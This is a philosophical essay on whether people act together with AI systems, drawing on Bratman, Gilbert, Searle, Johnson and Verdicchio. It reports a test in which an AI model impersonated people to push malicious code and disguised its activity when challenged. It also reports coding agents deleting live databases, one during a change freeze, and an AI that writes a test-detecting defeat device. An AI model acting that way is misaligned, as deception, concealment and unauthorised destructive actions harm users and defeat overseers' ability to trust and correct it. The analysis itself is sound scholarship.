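# Whether People Collaborate with the Artefacts They Design

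## The question and the terms it needs

A carpenter who drives a nail with a hammer is using a tool. Philosophers disagree about whether the same is true of a passenger in a self-driving car, or a programmer who gives an AI system a task and returns to find it finished. Some hold that the person and the machine act together, roughly as two colleagues do. Others hold that the person uses the machine, however clever it is, and that talk of acting together is a figure of speech.

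Whether people collaborate with the artefacts they design affects who gets credit or blame for the outcome. People who act together usually share the credit or blame in some proportion, whereas the outcome of using a tool is attributed to its user and sometimes its maker. The question is still open, but people now speak readily of "collaboration" with AI systems and of AI "co-workers", as Katie Evans, Scott Robbins and Joanna Bryson observe in a paper whose abstract appears in *Do We Collaborate With What We Design?* (2023), a page from CASSIS, a research centre at the University of Bonn. They doubt that such words are harmless when the co-worker is a commercial product.

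### Artefacts and agents

An artefact is a thing people made for a purpose, from a hammer to an AI system. Most artefacts are not agents, and two parties can act together only if both are. Much of the debate relies on a definition of agency that the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit gave in their 2011 work on groups such as companies and states. It has three conditions:

1. An agent has representational states, which depict how things are around it.
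2. It has motivational states, which specify how it requires things to be.
3. It can process the two together, so that it steps in suitably when its surroundings fail to match what its motivational states specify.

A very simple robot can meet all three. Pettit (2023), in *Five elements of group agency*, describes one whose only goal is to stand objects upright on a table top. It scans the table for any glass, cup or bottle lying on its side, adjusts its movements to the object's size, shape, distance and direction, then rolls over, grips the object and lifts it. It may misjudge where a bottle is in poor lighting, or knock a glass off the table's edge, but it is still an agent because it is reliable in normal circumstances. A sunflower also reliably turns to face the sun, but it is not an agent. Only the sun's angle varies for it, and Pettit requires an agent to keep pursuing its goal through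 more significant changes than that. How significant the changes must be is a matter of intuition, so the lower boundary of agency is blurred.

The three conditions don't mention consciousness or a biological body. Köhler (2020), in *Instrumental Robots*, defends this omission by appealing to functionalism, the theory that a mental state is whatever plays a certain causal role. For example, the belief that there is beer in the fridge is the state that typically results from seeing beer there and, combined with wanting a beer, typically leads a person to go to the fridge. A computer program can have states with such roles. Köhler's example is the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero, which tracks the position on the board, aims to win and picks moves that tend to achieve that aim.

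Not everyone accepts such an undemanding test. The philosopher Daniel Dennett counts as an agent anything whose behaviour people can usefully predict by treating it as one, while List, in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, regards such predictability only as good evidence of agency. Enactivists are stricter and tie agency to the way living things build and maintain themselves. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, reports that the enactivists Barandiaran and Almendros conclude that large language models are not agents. On their view, people cannot collaborate with these models. Most of the philosophers who argue about collaboration, though, grant the machines some agency and ask what follows from it.

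They can do so because the agency they grant requires so little. Köhler divides agents into two classes. A moral agent, typically an ordinary adult, can understand reasons and criticism, and others can hold it responsible for what it does. A minimal agent pursues goals in response to how it represents its surroundings but cannot be morally responsible. Animals and young children are minimal agents, and so is the robot with the bottles. According to List, responsibility requires the ability to judge one's options as right or wrong and to respond to that judgment, access to the information needed to make it, and control over which option one takes.

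Minimal agency ranges from standing bottles upright to much more complex behaviour. Fourie recounts a cybersecurity test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5, then an unreleased model from the AI company Anthropic, researched the people who maintained a piece of software, invented several identities and tried to talk one maintainer into approving malicious code. When someone challenged it, the model altered its earlier activity to look harmless. Fourie still thinks it unlikely that any AI system meets the high threshold for moral agency. Köhler assumes the same without arguing for it, because most philosophers agree and because the puzzles about responsibility would otherwise disappear, since a machine that was a moral agent would be responsible for its conduct as an adult is. List sees no barrier in principle to building a machine that is a moral agent.

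### Which human?

"Humans working with AI" can refer to people in very different roles. The designer makes the artefact. The commissioning user orders it or deploys it for a purpose. The end user operates it or deals with it. The owner may be any of these people or somebody else. A hobbyist who builds a robot to tidy the garage fills all four roles, while an office worker whose company has installed a chatbot is only an end user.

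List sorts the roles a little differently, into enacting, authorising and designing, and puts regulators among those who authorise. Each role brings some responsibility, but only to someone who fills it in the right way. An operator, for instance, must act knowingly, willingly and without coercion. Having played some part in a machine's history is not enough, just as parents are not ordinarily responsible for what their grown children do.

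At work, a machine's designer and its end user are usually different people. Evans, Robbins and Bryson expect that employers will own and operate most people's AI "co-workers". They say the person who sets the machine's goals may have different interests from the person who works alongside it. Whether a machine collaborates with its designer is therefore a separate question from whether it collaborates with an end user, and the answers could differ.

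### Causing, answering and deserving

Responsibility also has several senses. Something is causally responsible for an outcome if it helped bring it about, as a storm or a faulty brake can. It is morally responsible if it is a fitting target of blame or praise. Legal responsibility is whatever the law assigns, and the law can assign it without moral fault. Under strict liability, which List considers for some AI systems, owners or operators pay for the harm a system does even if nobody can show negligence or intent. A company can be a legal agent, which can make contracts and be sued, whether or not philosophers agree that it is a moral agent.

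*Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (Nyholm, 2017) compares two car crashes from 2016 that show how these senses differ. On 14 February, one of Google's self-driving cars hit a bus in Mountain View, California. Nobody was hurt, and Google accepted some responsibility. In May, a Tesla in "autopilot" mode collided with a truck that its sensors had missed, and the man in the Tesla died. Tesla replied that the customer is "always in control and responsible", but promised to improve the sensors. Nyholm reads this as Tesla admitting that its product may have been part of the cause while denying legal and perhaps also moral responsibility.

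Credit, the counterpart of blame, is praise, reward or recognition for something that went well. The two need not follow the same rule. Someone who carelessly sets a machine running deserves blame if it wrecks something, but hardly deserves praise if it happens to produce a masterpiece.

### The responsibility gap

Sometimes a machine causes harm for which it seems someone should be responsible, but nobody is. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap. List adopts Johannes Himmelreich's more exact definition, under which a gap exists when a merely minimal agent does something, nobody else is fully responsible for it, and a normal human who had done the same thing would have been responsible. Earthquakes leave no such gap because they involve no agent of any kind.

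*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) makes the best-known argument that machines will open such gaps. Sparrow imagines an aircraft directed by a sophisticated AI that bombs a column of enemy soldiers who have laid down their weapons and clearly want to surrender. The machine has not malfunctioned. It identified its target correctly, foresaw the result and had a reason to attack, perhaps that guarding prisoners would take too many resources. A human pilot who did this would be charged with a war crime, and Sparrow asks who should be tried when an AI does it.

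If the weapon attacks the wrong people because its programmers were negligent, they should be held responsible. But if they warned the buyers that this could happen, those who sent the weapon into battle anyway accepted the risk. A system that learns from experience may also make choices that its programmers neither foresaw nor encouraged, and this ability is part of what makes it autonomous. Blaming the programmers for those choices would be like blaming parents for what their children do after leaving home.

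The commanding officer seems a better candidate for responsibility. Armies already treat artillery this way. The officer who orders the firing accepts the risk that shells will land off target and answers for the deaths if they do. Sparrow agrees that this may be fair for a weapon that is merely unpredictable. But if a weapon really chooses its own targets, the officer's orders influence its actions without determining them, and Sparrow argues that at some point it becomes unfair to hold the officer responsible.

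The machine itself can be morally responsible, Sparrow argues, only if it can be punished, and it can be punished only if it can suffer. People could dock a robot's wages, lock it up or destroy it, but this would be punishment only if the robot suffered in a way that could move people to sympathy, and to remorse if it turned out to be innocent. Sparrow does not believe machines will ever meet this standard. A machine that did would have as strong a claim to moral concern as a human soldier, so sending it to war in a soldier's place would still put someone in danger.

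This predicament already arises with child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commanders do not fully control them but too little understanding to answer for what they do. Sparrow expects the same to be true of sophisticated robots for the foreseeable future. An army could declare the officer responsible, but it would then sometimes punish officers unfairly. Sparrow argues that if it does not, it wrongs the dead, because a just war requires that someone can answer for each killing. He concludes that deploying such weapons would be unethical.

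The argument depends mostly on the principle that nobody else can be responsible for what an autonomous agent does. Unpredictability alone cannot support it. Nyholm points out that a person who knowingly runs dangerous equipment on a randomising algorithm is responsible for the damage, and List too denies that unpredictability by itself excuses manufacturers and operators. Sparrow therefore has to rely on the machine's agency. Yet Sparrow describes a fully autonomous agent as one that has in some sense chosen its own ends, and the machines that supposedly create the responsibility gap are not fully autonomous. They must be autonomous enough to relieve humans of responsibility, but not so autonomous that they bear the blame themselves. The comparison with child soldiers helps less than it first appears to, because most people will want to blame the commander who armed the child.

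Philosophers turned to collaboration partly to deal with this problem. If a machine never acts quite alone, but always with people who start, supervise and manage what it does, the search for a responsible party can begin with those people. Nyholm argues this way and concludes that worries about responsibility gaps are much exaggerated. Köhler also thinks these people are responsible, but for a simpler reason: they used the machine.

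### A coding agent and a billing system

Wars and car crashes involve little besides harm. A case that includes a success is a better test because it raises questions of both credit and blame.

Suppose an employee asks a coding agent, an AI system that writes and runs software, to speed up the company's billing program. A laboratory built the agent, and the employer licenses it. The employee states the goal but not the method. The agent reorganises the program in a way none of the company's engineers had thought of, and a job that used to take all night now takes minutes. While doing this, it also deletes customer records, which nobody asked it to do.

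The laboratory is the designer here, the employer is the commissioning user and the employee is the end user. The agent meets List and Pettit's conditions for at least minimal agency, since it represents the state of the code, has a faster program as its goal and changes the code until it meets that goal.

Coding agents have already deleted live databases. According to Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'*, on 24 April 2026 the coding agent Cursor, running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, erased the production database and backups of PocketOS, a small software company, in nine seconds with a single call to the company's cloud provider. OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) lists lost reservations and customer records among the harms. The company's founder described 30 hours of chaos, though the data has since been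 recovered, according to Leib's *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (2026). Nine months earlier, Fortune (2025) published the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin's account of a similar loss, in which an agent from the software company Replit wiped a live database covering more than 1,200 executives during a freeze that should have prevented any changes.

Both agents afterwards produced something like a confession. Live Science's headline quotes the PocketOS agent, and Replit's agent admitted to acting without authorisation. A moral agent would say such things, but so might a system that has learned what people say when they have done wrong. On Sparrow's test, the words would count for nothing unless the agent actually suffered. The billing example does not settle which kind of system its agent is. But the faster program and the missing records came out of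 the same run, at the same person's request, so anyone who says that the employee and the agent made the program faster together also needs to explain who lost the records.

Some philosophers say the two acted together. One argument is that designer, user and artefact form a single "triadic" agency that produces the outcome. Another, from Nyholm, is that the machine is a junior partner whose agency people supervise. Other philosophers say the two did not act together. Köhler argues that a supervised agent can still be an instrument. Others argue that a machine is not a peer of the people around it if someone else always chooses its ends, a condition Evans, Robbins and Bryson call heteronomy. A third answer is that the two acted together in a weaker sense, because their interaction has some features of full joint action but the machine lacks the capacities for the rest.

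## What acting together requires

In *Walking Together*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert (1990) imagines Sue Jones out walking alone when a man in a black cloak starts to walk beside her, about a foot away. They keep the same pace and head the same way, but they are not going for a walk together. Gilbert asks what, at a minimum, would make it true that they were walking together. The same question arises for an employee and a coding agent working on the same program.

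Suppose Sue recognises the man as Jack Smith, whom she would like to get to know, and Jack feels the same about her. Each now wants to go on walking beside the other. But Sue may look worried, and Jack may be famous for keeping to himself, so each may think the other would rather be alone. Suppose, then, that each knows of the other's wish and knows that the other knows, which philosophers call common knowledge. Gilbert thinks this is still not enough for them to be walking together. If Jack drew ahead, Sue would want to call him back, but nothing has happened between them that entitles her to do so.

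Michael Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. Two friends are walking down Fifth Avenue alongside a man he calls the Stranger. All three avoid bumping into one another by adjusting their movements in full view of each other. The Stranger expects that they will all get down the street, but he does not intend it. He may even be looking for ways to hold the friends up.

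Most philosophers who work on the question conclude that the friends share an intention and the Stranger has no part in it, but they disagree about what makes the intention shared. Mattei (2025), in *Joint Guidance*, sorts their answers into three groups: what each person intends, the special way each person intends it, or who does the intending.

### Bratman: intentions that refer to each other

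Bratman explains acting together by what each person intends, starting from how individuals plan. People can rationally want incompatible things, but they cannot rationally intend them. Someone who intends an end has to settle on means to it in good time and rule out options that would prevent it. Belief alone does not create these demands, so a shy man who expects to offend someone at a party does not have to work out how.

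Shared intention, on this view, needs no new kind of mental state. It consists of ordinary intentions with unusual contents. Köhler quotes the conditions from Bratman's earlier work, for two people called Anna and Ben. If the activity is painting a house, they come to this:

1. Anna intends that they paint the house, and Ben intends that they paint the house.
2. Each intends that they do so in accordance with and because of both of these intentions, and because of subplans that mesh.
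3. All of this is common knowledge between them.

A subplan is a plan for how to do the joint activity, and two subplans mesh if it is possible to carry out both. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* gives the example of two people who each intend that they paint the house, but one plans to paint it all green and the other all purple. Bratman requires each of them to intend that their subplans mesh, even if they don't at the start, because that intention puts both under pressure to bargain until they do.

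Two of Bratman's examples show why the second condition is needed. In what he calls the mafia case, two people each intend that they go for a walk, and each plans to make it happen by twisting the other's arm. They meet the first condition but share no intention, since neither wants the walk to come about through the other's intention. In the other example, one person intends that the two of them go to New York and is glad that the other intends it too. The other means to drive, but the first plans to trick them onto a train. Here the intentions refer to each other, but the trickster does not intend that their subplans mesh.

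His 2008 version describes three further features. Each partner is at least slightly disposed to help the other if needed. Each partner's intention lasts only as long as the other's. The partners also respond to each other's intentions and actions in a way that keeps track of the joint activity. Two soldiers fighting to the death also respond to each other at every moment, but not in order to do something together.

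The account has met two main objections. The first is that it is circular, since "walking together" already seems to mean a joint action. Bratman replies that the friends and the Stranger are also walking together in a weaker sense, and that the intentions need only this sense. The second, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to the philosopher David Velleman, is that a person can intend only what is up to them, and whether two people dine together is never up to one of them alone. Bratman answers that a person can intend something that partly depends on others if they can reasonably predict that the others will play their part, just as a person can intend to spend the afternoon sunbathing if the forecast is good.

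Mattei thinks that people can share an intention and still not act together. Two climbers have agreed to lean back over a cliff edge on the count of three and descend on linked harnesses. At "three" they both faint from fear, slump into the correct position and go down in perfect time. Their intention led to the descent, but neither controlled it. Mattei concludes that joint action also requires the ability to guide the activity together as it unfolds, which involves representing the other person's task and feeling committed. The example is less of a problem for Bratman than Mattei suggests, because Bratman assumes that each partner's contribution is an intentional action, and fainting is not. Still, it draws attention to what happens after the intention has formed, which matters for a machine that people leave to work by itself.

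Köhler presents the three conditions as necessary and sufficient. Bratman (2008) claims only that his conditions are sufficient, and he leaves open that people might share intentions in other ways. So if a machine met all of Bratman's conditions, that would show that it acts together with its user, but it would take further argument to conclude that a machine that failed one does not.

### Shapiro: partners who give and take orders

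Bratman limits his account to cases where neither partner has authority over the other. It covers two people singing a duet but not an orchestra with a conductor. This is a serious limit here because the employee gives the coding agent instructions but takes none from it.

Scott Shapiro, a philosopher of law, has extended the account to such cases. As Köhler sets it out, two people act together under authority if theirs is a shared intentional activity, one of them has authority over the other in that activity, and the following also hold:

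- The one with authority intends that the subordinate adopt the content of the orders as subplans, and revise other subplans to mesh with them.
- The subordinate intends to do this.
- Both of these intentions are common knowledge.

A head chef and a cook who are preparing a banquet fit the description. The cook accepts the chef's decision about how to make the sauce, rather than bargaining over it as an equal would, and changes any plans that conflict with it. But the extension changes only how the plans come to mesh. The chef and the cook must still each intend that they prepare the banquet, so obedience alone is not enough for joint action.

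### Gilbert: joint commitment

Jack coughs and asks Sue whether he may join her, and she says that would be nice. Gilbert thinks this is probably enough for them to be walking together. If Jack now draws ahead without noticing, Sue is entitled to rebuke him, for example by telling him with some impatience to slow down, and he is obliged to notice the gap and do something about it. Prudence doesn't explain this, because if Jack merely wanted company, he would be foolish to lose Sue but would not owe her anything.

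Gilbert's explanation is that Jack and Sue have each offered their will to a pool of wills dedicated to one goal. Each expresses a readiness to commit that takes effect only when the other has done the same, so both become bound at the same moment and neither can end the commitment alone. The intention is shared because Jack and Sue hold it together, as what she calls a plural subject.

Gilbert's later *A Simple Theory of Acting Together* (2022) defines two or more people as acting together if and only if each acts to promote a certain goal in light of their joint commitment to endorse that goal as a body. They endorse it "as a body" by acting so that together they resemble a single person who has the goal. Because they made the commitment together, each has the standing to demand that the others keep to it. If José and Marta are walking to the bank together and José stops halfway, Marta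 can demand that he go on, but it is far from obvious that a bystander can. If José wants to go home, he needs Marta's agreement, unless they understood from the start that either could leave.

Bratman and Gilbert disagree about particular cases. Suppose Marta and José are going to the bank together, but Marta secretly plans to start a quarrel halfway and José plans to complain about his knee. Gilbert holds that getting to the bank can still be their collective goal, because they are jointly committed to it. On Bratman's conditions, they don't share an intention to get there, because neither of them intends to.

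Bratman gives two examples of joint action without obligations. In the first, two admirers of Ayn Rand sing together after each has told the other "no obligations". In the second, two men take part in ethnic cleansing, and one insists that the other may not stop without his permission, which Bratman regards as bluff. In his view, acting together often creates obligations, but they are ordinary moral ones that arise because people rely on each other. Gilbert replies that the obligations she means are not moral, and that partners in a crime can have the standing to make demands of each other that they ought neither to make nor to obey.

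### Searle and Tuomela: intending as "we"

John Searle (2010), in *Collective Intentions and Actions*, first published in 1990, starts from the intuition that collective intentions are primitive, meaning that no set of individual intentions adds up to a collective one. Ludwig (2007), in *Foundations of Social Reality in Collective Intentional Behavior*, quotes his best-known example. People are sitting around a park when it starts to rain, and they all run to a shelter in the middle. On another day, dancers run to the same spot with the same movements as part of an outdoor ballet. An observer could not tell the two scenes apart, but only the dancers each have a "we-intention", of the form "we are doing this", and run as part of carrying it out.

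Raimo Tuomela and Kaarlo Miller had tried to explain the intention to act together in terms of individual intentions and beliefs. On their account, each member of a group intends to do his or her part, believes that the conditions for success hold, and believes that the others believe this too. Searle's counterexample, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells, is a graduating class at a business school. Every graduate has read Adam Smith and intends to serve humanity by pursuing selfish interests. Each intends to do a part and has the required beliefs, but they are not acting together. Bratman's conditions are harder for the graduates to meet, because they need not intend that their plans mesh.

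Searle rejects group minds and holds that a we-intention belongs to an individual, who can have one even when nobody else does. Someone may think "we are pushing the car" while the other person leaning on it is only stretching before a run. The pusher has a we-intention, although there is no joint action. Ludwig also rejects group minds but sees no need to treat we-intentions as primitive. He argues that the concepts people already use to describe individual intentions are enough to explain collective ones.

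Tuomela's later theory is also based on a way of intending, which he calls the "we-mode". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, an intention in this mode always involves a group reason that all the participants share. Two neighbours who clear snow from a common driveway act for a group reason if they do it because both households need the driveway, but for private reasons that happen to coincide if each just wants to get a car out. This may be too strict, because politicians from rival parties can pass a law together even though each finds the other's reasons unacceptable.

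### The coding agent, condition by condition

The billing example is fairest to the agent if it behaves well for most of the job. Suppose it posts a plan before changing anything. The employee strikes out one step, and the agent revises the remaining steps to fit and reports its progress as it works. Later it deletes the customer records. The table shows how the agent fares under each account.

| Account | Requirement | Does the coding agent meet it? |
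|---|---|---|
| Bratman | Each intends that they do it | Open question of fact |
| Bratman | Each intends it to happen through both intentions and meshing subplans | In part; a question of fact |
| Bratman | Common knowledge | In part; a question of fact |
| Shapiro | The subordinate intends to adopt orders as subplans | Mostly, but Bratman's conditions apply too |
| Gilbert | Joint commitment, with obligations | No, in principle, if only moral agents can have obligations |
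| Searle | A we-intention | No, in principle, if we-intentions are biological |
| Tuomela | A group reason that all share | Open question of fact |

Bratman's requirement that each participant intend that *they* perform the activity is the hardest to judge. Köhler gives the example of a self-driving car, which may intend to drive to an address while its passenger intends to use it to get home. The car then does its whole job, though neither intends that they drive there together. Similarly, the coding agent's goal may simply be to make the program run faster, and it may treat the employee's messages as just another part of its environment.

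The two possibilities would lead to different behaviour if the employee didn't do their part. Suppose the employee has to approve any change to live data, and the approval doesn't come. An agent that only wants a faster program will get round the missing approval if it can, while an agent that intends the job to be done through the employee's intentions as well as its own will wait or ask. The Replit agent that wiped a live database during a freeze on changes behaved in the first way. But human colleagues also break freezes, so one lapse does not show what an agent generally intends.

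The same requirement applies to the employee, which people discussing machines easily forget. If the employee intends only to use the agent, the two share no intention in Bratman's sense, however sophisticated the agent is. Two employees could therefore run identical software, and only one of them might meet the condition.

The agent does better on meshing subplans, since it revised its plan to fit the employee's, but the deletion counts against it. An employee who wants faster billing presumably also plans to bill the same customers next month, which is impossible without their records. But Bratman requires only that each partner intend the subplans to mesh. The agent might have had this intention and carried it out badly, like a new colleague who misjudges which files are safe to remove. Or it might have considered only the plans the employee had typed in. A single run isn't enough to tell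 which, but over many runs, an agent with the intention should tend to check before it destroys anything and ask when it can't tell what the employee wants.

The posted plan also gives the employee and the agent some common knowledge, since both can consult it and each can tell that the other has done so. However, the employee cannot tell from the plan whether the agent intends anything at all. Philosophers disagree about that, and it is odd to call something common knowledge when experts dispute it. But people know what their colleagues intend without first settling the philosophy of mind, and perhaps the employee knows what the agent intends in the same way.

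Mutual responsiveness depends more on how people work than on what the software can do. An employee and an agent respond to each other if they trade changes all afternoon, but not if the employee types one sentence and goes home for the night. More capable agents may therefore be worse partners in this respect, since people can leave them alone for longer. Human partners also divide up work and separate, but they normally stay within reach in case something goes wrong.

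Shapiro's version suits the agent best, because taking instructions as subplans and fitting everything else around them is close to what its designers built it to do. The two parties still act together only if both intend that they do the job.

### Does the agent fail in principle?

Köhler argues that on Gilbert's account a machine that is not a moral agent could not take part in a joint action, because only agents with the capacities of a moral agent can have obligations. Gilbert's own remarks make this less certain. She doubts that these obligations are moral, and she thinks people who lacked the concept of a moral duty could probably still go for a walk together. A five-year-old who is out with a parent and shouts "Wait for me!" seems to have every right to do so. Köhler counts young children as minimal agents, so it would take a separate argument to show that agents who cannot be morally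 responsible also cannot be jointly committed.

There may be an argument that the coding agent and the employee have no joint commitment. To owe somebody something, an agent presumably has to grasp a demand as a demand, and not just change course in response. A sharp message changes what the coding agent does next, but so would a revised specification. In a joint commitment, each party also owes something to the other. The employee can close the window halfway through the job without the agent's agreement, and hardly anyone would think this wronged the agent. Gilbert does allow for partners who understand from the start that either may leave at any time, like Patty, who falls in with Fred on Fifth Avenue for as long as it suits them both. But she holds that any joint commitment obliges its parties to each other while it lasts. If nobody can owe the coding agent anything, then it has no joint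 commitment with the employee, even a loose one.

Searle's account excludes machines more firmly. Köhler reads him as holding that we-intentions are a biological phenomenon, which would mean that no program could have one, whatever it did. Ludwig also attributes to Searle the principle that a mental state must be conscious or disposed to produce conscious states. On that principle, a machine without consciousness would have no intentions of any kind. One could drop the biological claim and keep the rest of the account, but Köhler points out that there would then be no informative way to check whether a machine had a we-intention, because the account treats we-intentions as primitive states, which have no parts to look for.

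Being biological does not guarantee collaboration either. Kaufmann's *Collective Intentionality* cites the psychologists Hannes Rakoczy and Michael Tomasello, who hold that chimpanzees hunting in groups coordinate their individual goals but form no joint intentions based on coordinated plans. On Searle's account, an employee who says "we sped up the billing" may have a real we-intention, like the person pushing the car, while the agent has none.

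Nothing in Tuomela's idea of a group reason obviously rules out a machine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a related idea, team reasoning, in which each member asks what would be best for the group and then works out their own part. A program could follow that procedure. But all the participants have to share the reason, and the employee may be the one who lacks it, perhaps because they wanted a faster program in order to impress a manager.

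### Meeting the conditions or behaving as if

The argument that a 2026 coding agent meets some of Bratman's conditions rests on functionalism, which defines mental states only by their causal roles. The robot that stands bottles upright is a minimal agent, but that does not give it intentions in Bratman's sense, and Bratman says that not all agents are planning agents. A coding agent comes much closer, because it breaks a large job into steps, chooses means for each, keeps to its plan over a long run and drops options that the plan rules out. When the employee changes the plan, the agent changes the steps that depended on it. For a functionalist, states that play this role are intentions, and those that incorporate the employee's plans are at least partway to being the intentions Bratman describes.

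Yao (2026) disputes this conclusion in *Acting with AI*, which applies Bratman's ideas to tort law. Yao uses five conditions from Bratman's early writing and grants that AI agents imitate three of them by adjusting to feedback, breaking the user's goals into subplans and keeping track of a task over many exchanges. But Yao holds that they form no we-intentions, have no normative commitments and cannot take part in genuine common knowledge, so users encounter a "functional illusion" of shared activity. Yao's only support for this denial is a 2004 article by Luciano Floridi and J. W. Sanders, written long before any such system existed.

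According to functionalism, a state that plays the whole role of an intention is an intention, not an illusion of one. The critic can therefore either find a part of the role that the agent's states do not play or reject functionalism. Fourie reports a distinction that would support the second option. The business ethicist Manuel Velasquez argued that only individual persons have "intrinsic" intentions, because such intentions reside in conscious minds and only persons have these. He held that companies have only "as if" intentions, by analogy or because people decide to treat them as having intentions. A critic could say that coding agents also have only "as if" intentions.

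If a critic rejects functionalism and holds that the machine has only as-if intentions, then presumably it also has only as-if goals and beliefs, and so is not even a minimal agent in the full sense. That position is consistent, but it settles the matter before the question of acting together comes up. Philosophers who grant on functionalist grounds that the machine is an agent cannot then appeal to its lack of consciousness just to deny that it collaborates. They have to show that it lacks part of the functional role that collaboration requires, most likely the intention that *we* do this, as opposed to the intention that it get done.

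## Designer, user and artefact as one combined agency

Bratman, Gilbert, Searle and Tuomela all explain acting together by what the participants intend or have committed themselves to, so a machine without intentions or commitments cannot take part. By contrast, Johnson and Verdicchio (2018), in *AI, agency and responsibility*, count an artefact as part of the agency behind an outcome even though they think it has no intentions.

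They start from two kinds of agency. When someone tells a friend that it is time to go, the telling comes from an intention. An alarm clock can alert the friend just as well, but only through a chain of physical causes. Johnson and Verdicchio call the first kind intentional agency and the second causal agency. Their argument has four steps:

1. Artefacts have causal agency, because they help to produce outcomes.
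2. People also have intentional agency, because their intentions start the chain of causes.
3. When people act with artefacts, neither kind of agency explains the outcome alone.
4. The agency that produces the outcome therefore belongs to a triad of user, designer and artefact.

In triadic agency, the user has a goal and delegates it to the designer, the designer creates an artefact to achieve it, and the artefact supplies the necessary causal power. "User" here means the commissioning user, who may not be the end user.

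### The Volkswagen case

In 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency discovered that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars in the United States with a "defeat device", software that used sensors to detect when the car was being tested. During a test, the software turned on equipment that reduced emissions by adjusting valves and catalytic converters. In regular driving it turned the equipment off, possibly to save fuel or improve performance, and emissions rose to as much as 40 times the legal limit.

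Johnson and Verdicchio treat top management as the user, since it wanted a car that met both the EPA's standards and certain performance targets. They treat the engineers as the designers and the defeat device as the artefact. Management said that the engineers had decided on their own to cheat once they realised that the engines would never pass without expensive improvements, because they did not want to bring their superiors bad news. But management had set both goals and created a company culture in which engineers feared the consequences of failure.

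The case is meant to support the third step. A full account of it has to cover both the people, to explain why anybody wanted to cheat, and the software, to explain how they managed it. Johnson and Verdicchio add that listing the two contributions separately is not enough, because each affected the other. The software carried out the engineers' intentions but also helped to shape them. Presumably nobody would have planned this particular fraud if software could not tell a test from an ordinary drive.

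The drivers do not fit this triad. They were the end users and ran the software every time they drove, but they had not commissioned it, and most of them presumably did not know it was there.

### When an AI writes the device

Johnson and Verdicchio then imagine that Volkswagen replaces its engineers with an advanced AI. Management tells the AI to get the car through the EPA test without making it more expensive, and the AI reports back when it has succeeded. The EPA later finds that the AI has written much the same defeat device as the engineers did.

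Management is still the user and the device is still the artefact, but the designer is now an AI. Johnson and Verdicchio hold that this AI has only causal agency, so it can be neither malicious nor negligent. To find out who is responsible, they look at a second triad, the one that produced the AI. Management is again the user, human software engineers are the designers, and their programming tools are the artefacts. Management may have asked for a system that solves problems whether or not the solutions are legal, or it may have asked for a law-abiding system and the engineers ignored the request.

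The same procedure applies if machines fill more of the roles. In the most extreme case, a superintelligent AI fills all three by setting the goal, designing the solution and carrying it out. Johnson and Verdicchio would then trace earlier triads back to the people who handed goals over to machines without setting adequate limits.

The first of these cases is no longer futuristic, since AI systems now write much real software, including most of the code at the leading AI companies. In the billing example, the employee is the user, the coding agent is the designer and the faster program is the artefact. The second triad is harder to fill in. In Johnson and Verdicchio's example, managers hired engineers to build an AI for the managers' own purposes. The laboratory built its coding agent for customers in general, and this employer only licensed it. The employer never delegated a goal to the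 laboratory the way Volkswagen's managers delegated one to their engineers.

It is also doubtful that the AI belongs in the same class as the device it wrote. The device follows fixed instructions, while the AI receives a goal, looks for a way to reach it and can tell when it has succeeded. By List and Pettit's definition it is an agent, though perhaps a minimal one. Johnson and Verdicchio reply that AI is computational and intentions are not, but they admit they have no decisive evidence against the opposite view.

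Johnson and Verdicchio could grant that the AI designer has intentions and still trace responsibility to humans, because a minimal agent can intend things without being morally responsible for them. But the triad would then include a machine that might be able to act together with the other members, and their argument leaves open whether it does.

### Latour's stronger claim

The sociologist Bruno Latour goes further. He helped found actor-network theory, which describes events as the work of networks of people and things and treats both in the same terms. Johnson and Verdicchio quote his test, under which something is an actor if it makes a difference to what another agent does and some trial could detect that difference. Anything that passes is exercising agency, whether or not it is human. Because "agent" sounds odd for a thing, Latour prefers "actant".

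Latour's best-known example is a gun. In *A Collective of Humans and Nonhumans*, he rejects both slogans of the American gun control debate, the campaigners' claim that guns kill people and the National Rifle Association's reply that people kill people. He argues that someone who only wanted to injure an enemy may want to kill once they are holding a gun, and that the gun is a different object in someone's hand than in a drawer. The actor is therefore a hybrid of the two, a "citizen-gun", with a goal that neither had before. Similarly, he writes that B-52s do not fly but the US Air Force does, because flying takes an association of people and things.

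Commenting on another chapter by Latour, its editors explain that actor-network theorists think the physical world resists people's wishes. Nobody can simply tell a car engine to get 100 miles per gallon, for example, and Volkswagen's engineers had a similar problem with their diesels. The editors add that these theorists do not think machines decide what to do as people do, so Latour does not mean that guns make plans.

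The example of the gun shows that tools can change what people want. Latour (2005), in *Reassembling the social*, says that they always do, and that this is what "actor" means. But it doesn't follow that the new goal belongs to the person and the gun together. It is simpler to say that the person now wants to kill, partly because they are holding the gun. Insults and alcohol can also change what a person wants without sharing the new goal.

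Latour also concludes that "responsibility for action must be shared among the various actants", guns included. Johnson and Verdicchio reject this, holding that the artefact shares in the agency but that responsibility always falls on humans.

### Contributing and acting together

Suppose a city commissions a bridge, engineers build it, and a commuter crosses it every morning to get to work. The city had a goal, the engineers created an artefact to achieve it, and the bridge holds people up, which is enough for triadic agency. The bridge also passes Latour's test, since the commuter would take another route or another job if it closed. But nobody would say that the commuter collaborates with the bridge to get to work.

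The bridge and the people around it influence each other. The commuter may have applied for the job because the bridge was there, and the city may have strengthened it because so many people use it. A defender of the triad might point out that people and artefacts influence each other, as the defeat device influenced the engineers, but this doesn't distinguish the triad from the bridge.

A better answer is that the defeat device, unlike the bridge, responded to its surroundings, but it responded only to signs of a test. Bratman's partners respond to each other's intentions and adjust their plans to fit, while the device would have done the same thing even if the engineers had changed their minds and told it to stop. A coding agent that revises its plan when the employee objects comes much closer to what Bratman describes. But it comes closer because of its abilities, and the triad includes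 the agent and the device on equal terms.

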